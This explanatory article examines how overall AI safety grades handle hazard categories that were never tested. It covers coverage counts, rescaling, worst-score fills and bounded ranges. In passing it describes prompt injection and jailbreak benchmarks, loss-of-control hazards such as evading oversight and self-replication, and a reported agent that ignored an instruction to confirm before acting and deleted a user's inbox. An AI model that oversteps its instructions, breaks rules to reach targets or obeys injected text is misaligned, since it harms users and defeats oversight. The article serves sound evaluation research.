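# How overall safety grades treat hazards that were never measured

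## What an overall safety grade is and how a hazard goes unmeasured

An overall safety grade is one letter, number or word that summarises how a product did on tests of several kinds of danger. Cars have star ratings, and AI systems now have similar grades. AILuminate, a benchmark (a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule) from the consortium MLCommons, rates chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. The Cloud Security Alliance launched another grade in 2025, made up of a score from 0 to 100 and a letter from A to F (Catteddu, 2026, *RiskRubric Updates*).

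No grader tests for every hazard. Some hazards have no test, and others have a test that nobody ran on the product being graded. The product still gets a single letter grade, and what that grade means depends partly on how the grader treats the missing results. A grader can end up treating them a certain way without ever choosing a rule.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In everyday speech, "hazard", "harm" and "risk" mean nearly the same thing. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind version 1.0 of the benchmark, distinguishes them using definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A hazard is a potential source of harm, harm is the damage itself, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. If a chatbot writes a persuasive script for a phone scam, the script is a hazard and a pensioner's lost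 savings are a harm. The risk depends on how many people ask for such scripts, how often the chatbot writes them, and how much the victims lose.

The OECD's definition is a little different. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an "AI incident", in which an AI system actually causes harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats those definitions. The most convenient definition for grading comes from *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which describes AILuminate's predecessor. It borrows from an international engineering standard to define a hazard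 as a "source or situation with a potential for harm", which covers a dangerous answer as well as a dangerous event.

The distinction matters because most safety tests measure only hazards. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

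Yu and colleagues also show how much a pass rate can differ from a risk. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate, a gap of less than three percentage points. But hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in the conversation data, so the estimated rate of bad exchanges was about 1 in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. These estimates still capture only part of the risk because they leave out severity.

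A hazard category is a named class of possible harm that a test can target, such as fraud or biological weapons. The grader's list of categories is its taxonomy, and the grader has to choose where one category ends and another begins. AILuminate's taxonomy has twelve categories and puts fraud under "nonviolent crimes", together with theft, drug offences and hacking. A score is the number a system gets on a test, either for one category or for all of them together. In AILuminate it is the percentage of answers that break the benchmark's rules, so lower is better. The overall grade condenses the categories into one verdict, which AILuminate reaches by comparing a system with a reference system.

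### Why graders want one grade

Ghosh and colleagues want a single top-level grade "to support Boolean decision-making by nontechnical users", meaning yes-or-no decisions such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A procurement officer has to decide whether to sign, and twelve separate results don't give her a single answer. AILuminate also publishes the category grades for experts who want to see where a system is weak.

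Statisticians debated whether to combine separate measurements into one number long before AI graders did. They call the result a composite indicator, meaning an index compiled from several individual indicators on the basis of an underlying model. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written mostly with country rankings in mind, describes both sides. Aggregators think a single number can capture something real and that it gets the attention of the press, and so of policymakers. Non-aggregators prefer to stop at a good set of separate indicators, mainly because they find the weighting arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the debate, but it lists a drawback that applies directly to safety grades: a composite may lead to bad policy if its makers ignore the dimensions that are hard to measure.

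That drawback matters more for a reader who needs a yes-or-no answer than for an expert, who can look for a missing row in the detailed results. The procurement officer has only the letter, and a B does not show whether it rests on twelve categories or three. Vidgen and colleagues considered stars, letters and medals, but rejected them as more likely to mislead than phrases such as "moderate risk".

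### Five ways a hazard goes unmeasured

A category is unmeasured when a system's grade uses no test result for that system in that category. This can happen in several ways, which call for different remedies.

A hazard may go unmeasured because it isn't on the benchmark's list. AILuminate's taxonomy, for instance, leaves out bias. MLCommons explains that the benchmark looks at one question and one answer at a time, while detecting bias takes a longer context or repeated interactions. Ghosh and colleagues also list environmental impact, which they call "untestable", and inaccurate medical advice as omissions. The taxonomy does have a "specialized advice" category that includes health, but an answer passes if it carries a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. A reader who sees a good grade in that category could easily assume that the medical advice had been checked for accuracy.

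Lists also go out of date. The first version of RiskRubric rated only models. By June 2026 Catteddu was writing that assessment at the model level "leaves substantial attack surface unmeasured", since companies were by then deploying agents (systems that plan and act through software tools) and the servers that supply those tools. The revised scheme adds a heading that the original six did not include, "excessive agency", meaning a system that oversteps its assigned scope, and gives it 16% of the weight. A hazard missing from the list leaves no blank cell, so people can notice the omission only by comparing the list with another one. Often there is no list to compare, because Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 benchmarks explicitly specify which risks they cover, and that only two looked for dangers nobody had foreseen.

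Sometimes the grader has named a hazard but has no test for it. Vidgen and colleagues listed 13 hazard categories and built tests for seven. For feasibility reasons, they did not build tests for the other six (specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content). Version 1.0 of the benchmark later covered these six, with elections included under specialized advice.

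Similar gaps exist across the whole field. For *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), researchers at Sapienza University of Rome and other institutions used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the European Union's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as fact. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The count includes only public benchmarks as of mid-2025, so companies may have run private tests, but a grader relying on public material at that time would have had no benchmark results for these loss-of-control hazards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that no benchmark yet checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises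 its own working record to save space.

A hazard can also go unmeasured because nobody has run an existing test on the particular system. This happens with new models and with old ones that have been changed, even slightly. MLCommons's rules for version 0.5 forbade publishers to alter the weights, safety features or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) of a system whose results they advertised. Under these rules, anyone who adds a new system prompt to a tested model has an untested system and must present it as one. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a well-graded model and writes its own instructions has a product with no grade.

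Other tests have been run, but the results were not published, or not in a usable form. MLCommons ran a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and removed the systems' names from the report. That is its policy for benchmarks still in development, and a reasonable one, but it means a buyer can't look up a particular model. Developers leave larger gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a grid of seven prominent models against a set of safety and responsibility benchmarks, filled in from what the developers reported. Most of the cells are empty, while the corresponding grid for capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and coding, is far fuller. Stanford HAI points out that the companies do test internally but seldom disclose the results in a comparable form. So an outsider usually can't tell whether an empty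 cell means the developer never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result. Those two possibilities should lead to rather different guesses about how the model would perform.

Finally, the testing may be too thin to settle anything. Calling such a hazard "unmeasured" stretches the word, because a result does exist, but a result that fits both a good grade and a bad one is little more useful to the grader than no result. This can happen even when a test has many prompts. The weapons test in version 0.5 had 2,290, built by inserting 110 short phrases into sentence templates. One phrase (Vidgen and colleagues give "make a bomb" as an example) therefore yields a request for instructions, a request for encouragement, a confession and so on.

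By a standard statistical rule, if a model has zero failures in *n* independent trials, a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is plausible at 95% confidence. If all 2,290 prompts count as independent, the upper limit after a perfect run is 0.13%, close to the 0.1% that the benchmark required for its best grade. If only the 110 phrases count, the limit is 2.7%. The reference model failed on 0.3% of these prompts, and the worst grade began at four times that rate, or 1.2%, so with a 2.7% limit a perfect run would be compatible with every grade on the scale. The right limit is presumably somewhere in between, since a model may refuse one phrasing and answer another. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged the lack of diversity and warned against using version 0.5 to judge any system's safety.

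Using more prompts doesn't always make a result reliable. AILuminate 1.0 uses 1,000 per category, yet Ghosh and colleagues report that the margin of error on a result can span several grades. The largest source of error they observed is the automatic evaluator, the set of AI models that classifies each answer as breaking the rules or not. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure with no margin of error, which makes unreliable results hard for outsiders to spot.

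### When a category does not apply

A hazard category is inapplicable, rather than unmeasured, when the hazard cannot arise for the system or when the behaviour would be harmless in its setting. AILuminate allows for this with what it calls contextual hazards. Sexual content, for example, is a hazard in an app for children but may be a desired feature in one for adults, so someone applying the standard to the adult app can switch the category off. Doing so omits nothing about that app's safety, whereas switching off biological weapons because the test was expensive would leave a hazard unmeasured.

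Official statisticians mark the difference with codes. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of an international standard for exchanging statistics, has one code for a value that cannot exist, another for data that exist but that nobody collected, and others for suppressed values and values of low reliability. It also has a general code for values missing for an unspecified reason, which is usually the one that fits an empty cell on an AI scorecard.

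The label is also easy to misuse or use loosely. In version 0.5, the table of prompts has "NA" wherever the benchmark did not pair a type of user with a hazard, such as vulnerable users with hate. People at risk of harming themselves can run into hateful answers, but the designers limited that type of user to the self-harm test. This is a defensible way to keep a first version small, but it means the cell is untested rather than inapplicable.

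### An example with two blanks

Take an invented AI system and a grader whose taxonomy has five categories. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Hazard category | Score |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 90 |
| Hate | 95 |
| Self-harm | 85 |
| Biological weapons | untested |
| Loss of human control | untested |

The grader gives an A from 90, a B from 80, a C from 70, a D from 60 and an F below that. Both untested categories apply to this system, because it can discuss biology and act through software tools. The three scores are well supported, unlike the thin ones described above, so the only difficulty is the two missing scores. The grader has promised its readers one letter, but rules that each sound sensible give grades as far apart as A and F.

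## Listing the hazards and counting how many were tested

Before deciding how to treat missing scores, a grader has to count them. This was easy for the invented system, because its five categories were given and each had either a solid score or none. For a real system, the grader has to calculate coverage, the share of a stated list of hazards that somebody has tested, and every step of that calculation involves some judgement.

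The grader first chooses a list of hazards, ideally one that the benchmark's designers did not write. Designers tend to list the hazards they know how to test. AILuminate, for instance, covers all twelve categories of its own taxonomy. The grader then reads each test and decides which hazards on the list it addresses. In a grid with a row for each hazard and a column for each test, the grader marks each cell as tested, thinly tested or untested. A hazard counts as tested if at least one test covers it properly. For the invented system, three of the five hazards were tested, or 60%.

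### How the list affects the count

That 60% depends on how finely the grader divides the hazards. If the grader splits fraud into phone scams, identity theft and fake investments, and the fraud test has enough prompts on all three, coverage rises to five out of seven without any new tests. Other ways of dividing the same list give lower figures.

| List | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The original five categories | 3 of 5 | 60% |
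| Fraud split into three, all tested | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Fraud split into three, only phone scams tested | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Loss of control split into three, all untested | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Fraud, hate and self-harm merged into one | 1 of 3 | 33% |

If *t* of *n* categories have a test, splitting a tested category into *k* tested parts changes the coverage from *t*/*n* to (*t* + *k* − 1)/(*n* + *k* − 1), which approaches 100% as *k* grows. Splitting an untested category into *k* untested parts changes it to *t*/(*n* + *k* − 1), which approaches zero. A grader who weights the categories can avoid these changes by dividing a category's weight among its parts so that its total stays the same, though someone still has to choose the weights.

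Splitting a category can also help. In the third row of the table, the finer list showed that the fraud test contained only phone scams. But a finer list is misleading if the grader copies the old mark to each new part instead of checking whether the test covers it. A coverage percentage means little without the list it is based on, and two percentages are comparable only if they use the same list.

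The lists that graders can borrow vary a lot in how many of their hazards can be tested by asking a chatbot questions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) sets out the twelve risk categories for generative AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They range from information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to environmental impacts and the integration of outside components. Asking a chatbot questions reveals little about the last two, so a grader who borrowed this list would start with gaps that more prompts could not fill.

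AIR 2024, a benchmark that draws on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, has a much more detailed taxonomy with several levels. According to Yu and colleagues, its designers compared three earlier benchmarks with the taxonomy's third level, and the best covered 71% of it. That benchmark's gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups.

### Matching tests to a legal list

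The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes these as the minimum that developers of the most powerful models must assess.

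*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give other risks equal attention, and notes that the final list of four barely refers to fundamental rights. A grader could therefore report 100% coverage of the Code's four risks without testing for discrimination.

The Code also has a longer list, with 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do). Prandi and colleagues used these 22 items in *Bench-2-CoP* to audit nearly 195,000 benchmark questions. Seventeen of the 22 have at least one question, so coverage is 77%. Coverage falls to 55% if an item needs 100 questions to count as tested, and to 27% if it needs 1,000. Offensive hacking, with 31 questions, and CBRN weapons, with 17, both fall below the 100-question threshold. No threshold is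 obviously correct, so a grader should state which one they used.

Matching the 22 items to the four systemic risks requires further judgement, because the Code doesn't specify which items belong to which risk. Prandi and colleagues worked out the links themselves. They put hallucination and bias under harmful manipulation, which brought that risk's share to 88.2% of all questions. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Loss of control got 844 questions, but 813 of these came from an item called "misalignment" and mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories. Such knowledge is little evidence that a model will let people switch it off, so a strict grader would mark loss of control as untested.

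The audit's zeros for loss-of-control hazards such as self-replication also need careful interpretation, because Prandi and colleagues looked at only six benchmarks, mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Their survey of developers' documents lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test, for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it isn't among the six. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* includes RepliBench, a set of 86 self-replication tasks released a few months before the audit. So a grader in mid-2025 could have found a public test for at least one of these hazards, though not among the benchmarks that developers usually quoted.

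A different selection of tests fills all four cells. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models on each of the Code's four risks, using 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks. They matched each benchmark to specific harms, and then each harm to one of the four risks. Including the harms makes the mapping easier to dispute, since a critic can object to a particular link. Readers can also open any risk on the public dashboard to see which benchmarks were used for it.

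Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree with their mapping and that some harms are weakly represented or absent. If a harm is missing from the loss-of-control questions, the published table doesn't show the gap, because loss of control still gets a letter grade. The researchers also reworded the questions, partly because models may have memorised the originals. A human rater compared a sample of the new versions with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, with the lowest rate for manipulation. Some questions may therefore now be under the wrong heading.

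### What a tick in the grid can hide

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis*, Miles Li and colleagues built a more detailed grid for AI agents, checking 40 benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026 against ten risks. A benchmark got a full mark for a risk if testing that risk was one of its stated aims, and a partial mark if some of its test cases happened to involve it. Li made the initial marks alone. Three language models then checked them for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the marks' reliability because the models could see the existing marks.

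Nine of the ten risks have at least three benchmarks with a full mark, so coverage is 90%. The exception is robustness, which includes whether an agent stays equally safe when someone rephrases a request. Seven benchmarks have a partial mark for robustness, so a grader who accepts partial marks could report 100%.

The number of benchmarks for a risk is a poor guide to how thoroughly they test it. Seven benchmarks cover memory, for example, and the six devoted to it all involve attacks, such as planting false records in an agent's memory. None covers the loss of safety instructions when an agent summarises its own record, which Li and colleagues argue has already happened outside the laboratory. They cite a February 2026 post by Summer Yue, who had told her agent to confirm before acting and then watched it rush to delete her inbox.

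All three benchmarks for environmental risk involve robots in simulated households. Li and colleagues define the category to also include unauthorised financial transactions and tampered software components, so a bank would learn nothing from a tick for "environment" about the risks that matter to it. All nine benchmarks for multi-agent systems run in sandboxes (closed test environments) and give the agents only a limited set of tools, so they can't show what such a system would do with wider powers.

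Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure unsafe behaviour but not whether the agent can do anything useful. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on them. A grader who records only that a test exists will also miss this problem, so it helps to note beside each mark what kind of test it was and what the agent was able to do.

### Whether one tested hazard says anything about another

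Gaps in coverage would matter less if models that did well on one hazard also did well on the others. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing twelve models' results on four benchmarks. AgentHarm consists of requests for an agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking rules.

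To measure agreement they used Kendall's *W*, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and each model's ranks are then added up. If the benchmarks agree, the safest model has a very low total and the least safe a very high one. If they disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals bunch together. For *m* benchmarks and *n* models without ties,

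*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Identical rankings give a *W* of 1.

Li and colleagues report a *W* of 0.10 with a *p*-value of 0.94, which means that random rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. The average *W* for four random rankings is 0.25, so the four benchmarks agreed less than random rankings typically would. *W* would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

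This null result comes from a small sample, the eleven models with complete data. Ten of them tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark contributes almost no ranking. With the standard correction for ties, the published scores give a *W* of about 0.19 rather than 0.10, which is still below the chance average. The test could also have missed a modest relationship, because a *W* of 0.4, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2 between pairs of rankings, would not have been significant. Li and colleagues found no evidence of agreement, but they did not show that the hazards are unrelated, and their four benchmarks cover only three of the ten risks.

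Some individual results are more informative than *W*. Grok 4.20 had the worst AgentHarm score, 0.74. The next worst was 0.20, and that gap is much too large to be sampling error. Grok also had the worst score on ODCV-Bench, but on AgentDojo it was the safest model, with attacks succeeding 40% of the time. Guessing its AgentDojo result from the other two would have been badly wrong, so it is risky for graders to fill in a missing score from a model's scores on other benchmarks.

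Almost every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the 50 in InjecAgent did. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo failures are genuine, because the models ranked in much the same order across most of its simulated workplaces. But a fault in the set-up or scoring would look just as consistent if it affected every workplace. Either benchmark alone would be enough to mark prompt injection as tested, so the grader would record near-total failure or a perfect score depending on which one was available.

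### Which tests developers report

The audits above mostly check whether a test exists for each hazard. A grade also needs a result from that test for the particular system, so the share of hazards that have a test is only an upper limit on the share that any one grade covers.

The AI Index's grids comparing seven prominent models suggest how far below that limit a grade based on developers' published results would fall. In the safety and responsibility grid, Stanford HAI found results for only 5 of 63 cells (8%), three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. In the capabilities grid, 36 of 63 cells (57%) are filled.

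The 8% counts results on specific benchmarks, and counting by hazard would presumably give a higher figure. A developer that measured bias with its own test instead of BBQ, the bias benchmark in the grid, would have a blank there. Four of the nine rows (HarmBench, Cybench, StrongREJECT and WMDP) come under security, so a developer that published only one of them would have three blanks in a category where it had reported something. For a grader who wants to compare several models on the same test, though, the 8% is about right.

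Outside testers measure little of what developers leave out. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known independent platforms, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics. It says this is partly because qualities such as fairness are hard to score, since a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. That explanation is less convincing for resistance to jailbreaks, which testers can measure in much the same way for any chatbot. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers vary in whether and how they report it.

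### Hazards on nobody's list

Coverage is the number of hazards tested divided by the number listed, so it leaves out any hazard that nobody has named. If the invented grader's list of five had missed five other hazards, the real coverage would be three out of ten, but the grader would still report 60%. No formula can correct for this, because nobody knows how many hazards are missing, and the number would also depend on how finely one divides them into categories.

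Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks with the "Rumsfeld matrix" to find out how often safety benchmarks test for more than familiar dangers. This risk-management tool classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Type of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks with established tests | 170 | Fixed prompts that tend to elicit toxic language |
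| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety testers overlook | 5 | Performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | Games between agents that reveal unexpected group behaviour |

The researchers searched major AI conferences and preprints for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related keyword in the title or abstract. They read and classified the papers in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 papers but continued to 210 to make sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

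Stopping the search this way is good for finding out what kinds of benchmark exist but less good for estimating how common each kind is, and Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative. The search also favoured known risks, because much open-ended testing, in which experts attack a system to see what goes wrong, never results in a paper with "benchmark" in its abstract. The 81% share for known knowns may therefore make safety testing as a whole look narrower than it is, but it is still a reason for caution about grades that rest on benchmarks.

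Designers say which risks they leave out for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%). Yu and colleagues' main text ambiguously refers to the risks that benchmarks "uncover", but the appendix on coding makes clear that they meant risks not covered. A grader who checks the other two-thirds against an outside list will still miss any risk that the list also omits.

Researchers often find new categories of hazard by watching what happens to users. Stanford HAI describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues analysed more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for the AI companion app Replika. They identified six types of harm, including "relational transgression", and found that some users went along with harmful behaviour because they trusted or depended on the chatbot. Most safety frameworks have no category for such harms because their designers were thinking of false or toxic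 answers, not relationships that develop over months.

Graders can look for hazards missing from their lists by checking the lists against reported incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. An incident that fits none of a grader's categories suggests a missing category. This check works only for hazards that have already led to incidents, and the database over-represents English-language media and prominent cases, so it is likely to miss harms in places that reporters rarely cover.

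Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must instead assess the four specified risks and look for further systemic risks that their own models might pose, based on what the models can do and how people are likely to use them. This makes developers responsible for extending the list. A grader can check whether a developer searched for new hazards, but can't calculate what share of them it found, because the list has no fixed length.

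## Calculating an overall score when categories are missing

The invented system has scores of 90 for fraud, 95 for hate and 85 for self-harm, but none for biological weapons or loss of human control. The calculations here give all five categories equal weight, so the grader needs a rule for the 40% of the weight that has no score. The formulas for averages also hold for unequal weights.

Let *c* be the coverage by weight, *A* the average of the measured scores, and *U* the average that the unmeasured categories would have scored if someone had tested them. With complete testing, the overall score would be

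*S* = *cA* + (1 − *c*)*U*.

For the invented system, *c* is 0.6 and *A* is 90, so *S* = 54 + 0.4*U*. The grader doesn't know *U*, and the letter grade depends heavily on it.

| Average of the two missing scores | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 90 to 94 | A |
| 65 to just under 90 | 80 to just under 90 | B |
| 40 to just under 65 | 70 to just under 80 | C |
| 15 to just under 40 | 60 to just under 70 | D |
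| Below 15 | 54 to just under 60 | F |

Any rule that averages these results into one score effectively replaces *U* with a number, even if the grader doesn't realize it.

### Leaving the gaps out

The simplest rule, rescaling, averages only the categories that have scores. The grader multiplies each measured category's score by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the total weight of those categories. For the invented system, this gives 270 ÷ 3 = 90, an A.

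Rescaling still requires a guess about the missing categories. If *U* equals *A*, the equation above becomes *S* = *cA* + (1 − *c*)*A* = *A*, which is the rescaled score. Otherwise, *S* differs from *A* by (1 − *c*)(*U* − *A*). So the rescaled score is correct only if the missing categories would have scored the same, on average, as the measured ones. A grader who gives the invented system a grade of A assumes that it would average 90 on biological weapons and loss of control, although nobody has asked it any questions about either.

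The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which wrote the handbook on composite indicators with the OECD, calls this "shadow imputation" in its training courses. Imputation means filling a missing score with an estimate. According to Domínguez-Torreiro (2019), in *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data*, shadow imputation is the default among people who build composite indicators and is a treatment of the data "even if it goes unnoticed".

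When an index groups its indicators, the hidden estimate also depends on the grouping. Saisana, Becker and colleagues (2017), in *COIN Tool (beta version)*, a spreadsheet for building such indices, explain that a blank in effect gets the score of the smallest group it belongs to. Suppose the grader puts self-harm and biological weapons under "physical harm", and fraud, hate and loss of control under "other harm". Physical harm then scores 85 and other harm 92.5. If the groups count for two-fifths and three-fifths, so that each category keeps its original weight, the total is 89.5. The grouping alone changes the grade to a B.

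Rescaling is easy to explain, uses only test results, and doesn't lower a system's score when the grader adds a hazard before anyone has built a test for it. It is also reasonable when the missing category closely resembles the measured ones. If a grader had tested phone scams and identity theft but not fake investments, assuming a similar score would be a fair guess, but guessing a score for biological weapons from one for hate speech would be much harder to defend.

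A grader can also pick a rule for missing scores by accident. Saisana and colleagues' formula for an equally weighted average uses Excel's AVERAGE function, which skips empty cells. Their formula for a weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds the products, so an empty cell counts as zero. If the two untested cells are left blank and each category has a weight of 0.2, the first formula gives the invented system 90 and the second gives it 54. Saisana and colleagues warn users to check for blanks that Excel could read as zeros.

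### Filling the gaps with a fixed score

Counting a blank as zero can also be a deliberate policy. Under the worst-score rule, the grader gives every unmeasured category the lowest possible score, which gives the invented system a score of 270 ÷ 5 = 54, an F.

The main arguments for this rule are that it encourages testing and is cautious. A developer can't do worse by running a test and publishing the result, and a buyer can rely on 54 as a minimum, because no result in the two missing categories could bring the average below it. As an estimate, though, 54 is nearly always too low, since it is right only if the system would score zero in both categories. The rule also gives the same zero to a system that helped with every request about biological weapons and to one that was never tested on them. It penalizes small developers who can't afford the tests. If no test for a hazard exists yet,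 it lowers every system's score for something no developer can fix, which gives graders who use the rule a reason to keep the list of hazards short.

A milder version fills each gap with 50, the middle of the scale. With two categories missing, the invented system gets 370 ÷ 5 = 74, a C. A 50 is neutral only in relation to the ends of the scale, although people tend to call it a neutral fill. It is an F on the grader's own letter scale, and it can be far from any result that real systems get. In Yu and colleagues' figures, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates were above 95%, so a fill of 50 would be a severe penalty.

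### Reporting a range

The grader can calculate the overall score at both extremes instead of choosing one value for *U*. The overall score would be 54 if both missing scores were 0 and 94 if both were 100. Without further assumptions, it could be anywhere in this score range, which includes all five letter grades.

If *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest possible scores in a category, the width of the range is

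[*cA* + (1 − *c*)*H*] − [*cA* + (1 − *c*)*L*] = (1 − *c*)(*H* − *L*),

or the missing weight times the length of the scale. For the invented system that is 0.4 × 100 = 40 points. The measured scores cancel out, so doing better on fraud would move the range upwards without making it any narrower. The B, C and D bands are each ten points wide, so a range can fit inside one of them only if the missing weight is below 10%, and even then it may straddle a boundary. With equal weights and a single gap, this takes a list of at least eleven categories.

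The method comes from the economist Charles Manski, who in *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) traces the argument to his 1989 article on what can be learned about a population when some people's answers are missing. His equation has the same form as the one above. The population average is the average among people who answered times their share of the population, plus the average among those who didn't times their share. He calls the resulting interval an identification region. When the data narrow a quantity to an interval but not to a point, statisticians call this partial identification.

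Unlike the grader's range, Manski's interval has some sampling error at each end, because his respondents are a random sample. The grader's five categories are the whole list, so the range is exact apart from errors in the three test scores.

Manski allows assumptions if someone can defend them. Weak assumptions narrow the range of possible scores, and strong enough ones reduce it to a single score. Suppose biosecurity experts and control researchers had good reason to think that the invented system would score at least 40 in each missing category. The range would then be 70 to 94, which rules out a D or an F. A grader could publish that range along with the reason for assuming at least 40, and readers who found the reason weak could go back to 54 as the lower bound.

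When a decision requires a single number and nobody can justify any assumption, Manski recommends the midpoint, because it minimises the largest possible squared bias. The midpoint of 54 and 94 is 74, which is also the score with a neutral fill, so the same reasoning supports using a neutral fill here. A score of 74 can be wrong by at most 20 points, while the rescaled score of 90 could be 36 points too high and the worst-score result of 54 could be 40 points too low.

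Minimising the largest error makes sense if overrating a system is as bad as underrating it. A hospital choosing a chatbot for suicidal patients would probably consider overrating worse, and might reasonably prefer a lower figure.

### Estimating the missing scores

A grader who has results for many systems can try to estimate *U* from them. The crudest method fills in each missing category with the other systems' average score. If other systems averaged 70 on biological weapons and 50 on loss of control, the invented system would get 54 + 0.4 × 60 = 78, a C. More refined methods copy the scores of the few systems with the most similar results in the measured categories, or use a regression to predict the missing score from the measured ones. All of these methods need other systems' results in the missing category, so none of them works if no test for that category exists.

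How good the estimates are depends on why the scores are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, which the OECD handbook explains using income surveys. They apply to safety tests as follows.

Scores are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any score or any other characteristic of the system. This happens, for example, when a grader can run only three of five tests and picks them by lottery. Rescaling then gives the right answer on average over many lotteries, though it can still be badly wrong for one system.

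Scores are called "missing at random" if whether they are missing depends only on things the grader can see, even if the gaps follow a pattern. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes missing results as increasingly common in tests of language systems, partly because large models are expensive to run. If scores are missing only because of cost, and untested models would score like tested models of the same size, the grader can estimate the missing scores from tested models of similar size.

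Scores are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on what the score would have been. This happens when a developer runs a weapons test, dislikes the result and keeps it private. It can also happen without concealment, if a team skips a test because everybody expects the model to fail it. Estimates from published scores will then tend to be too high, because low scores are more likely to be missing.

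A grader can't tell from the data which of these situations applies, because checking whether the missing scores resemble the visible ones would require seeing the missing scores. The OECD handbook warns that there is no statistical test for whether scores are missing not at random, and Manski calls the assumption that they are missing at random untestable.

### How much to trust an estimate

Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice. Domínguez-Torreiro, a JRC trainer, tells students that methods designed for data missing at random are "still pretty good" when that assumption fails, citing a well-known review by Schafer and Graham. Manski thinks researchers trust such methods far too readily. He quotes a description of the American Housing Survey in which the US Census Bureau admits it doesn't know how close its imputed values are to the real ones, and he praises the bureau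 for being unusually frank.

For safety grades, Manski's scepticism seems more justified. The relaxed view works best where indicators are correlated, as many national statistics are. One method Domínguez-Torreiro recommends, expectation maximisation, alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the statistical model until both stop changing much. He says it needs correlations of about 0.6 between indicators to predict well. A grader who wants to predict one safety score from others therefore needs evidence that the scores are strongly correlated. Li and colleagues' small comparison of agent benchmarks did not provide that evidence.

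The handbook suggests checking an imputation method by hiding some of the known scores, estimating them, and comparing the estimates with the true scores. Suppose the grader of the invented system hides each of its three scores in turn and predicts it from the average of the other two. The prediction for fraud is exactly right, and those for hate and self-harm are each off by 7.5 points, so the average error is 5 points. This small error seems to support rescaling, but the check covers only measured categories, and the unmeasured ones may differ from them.

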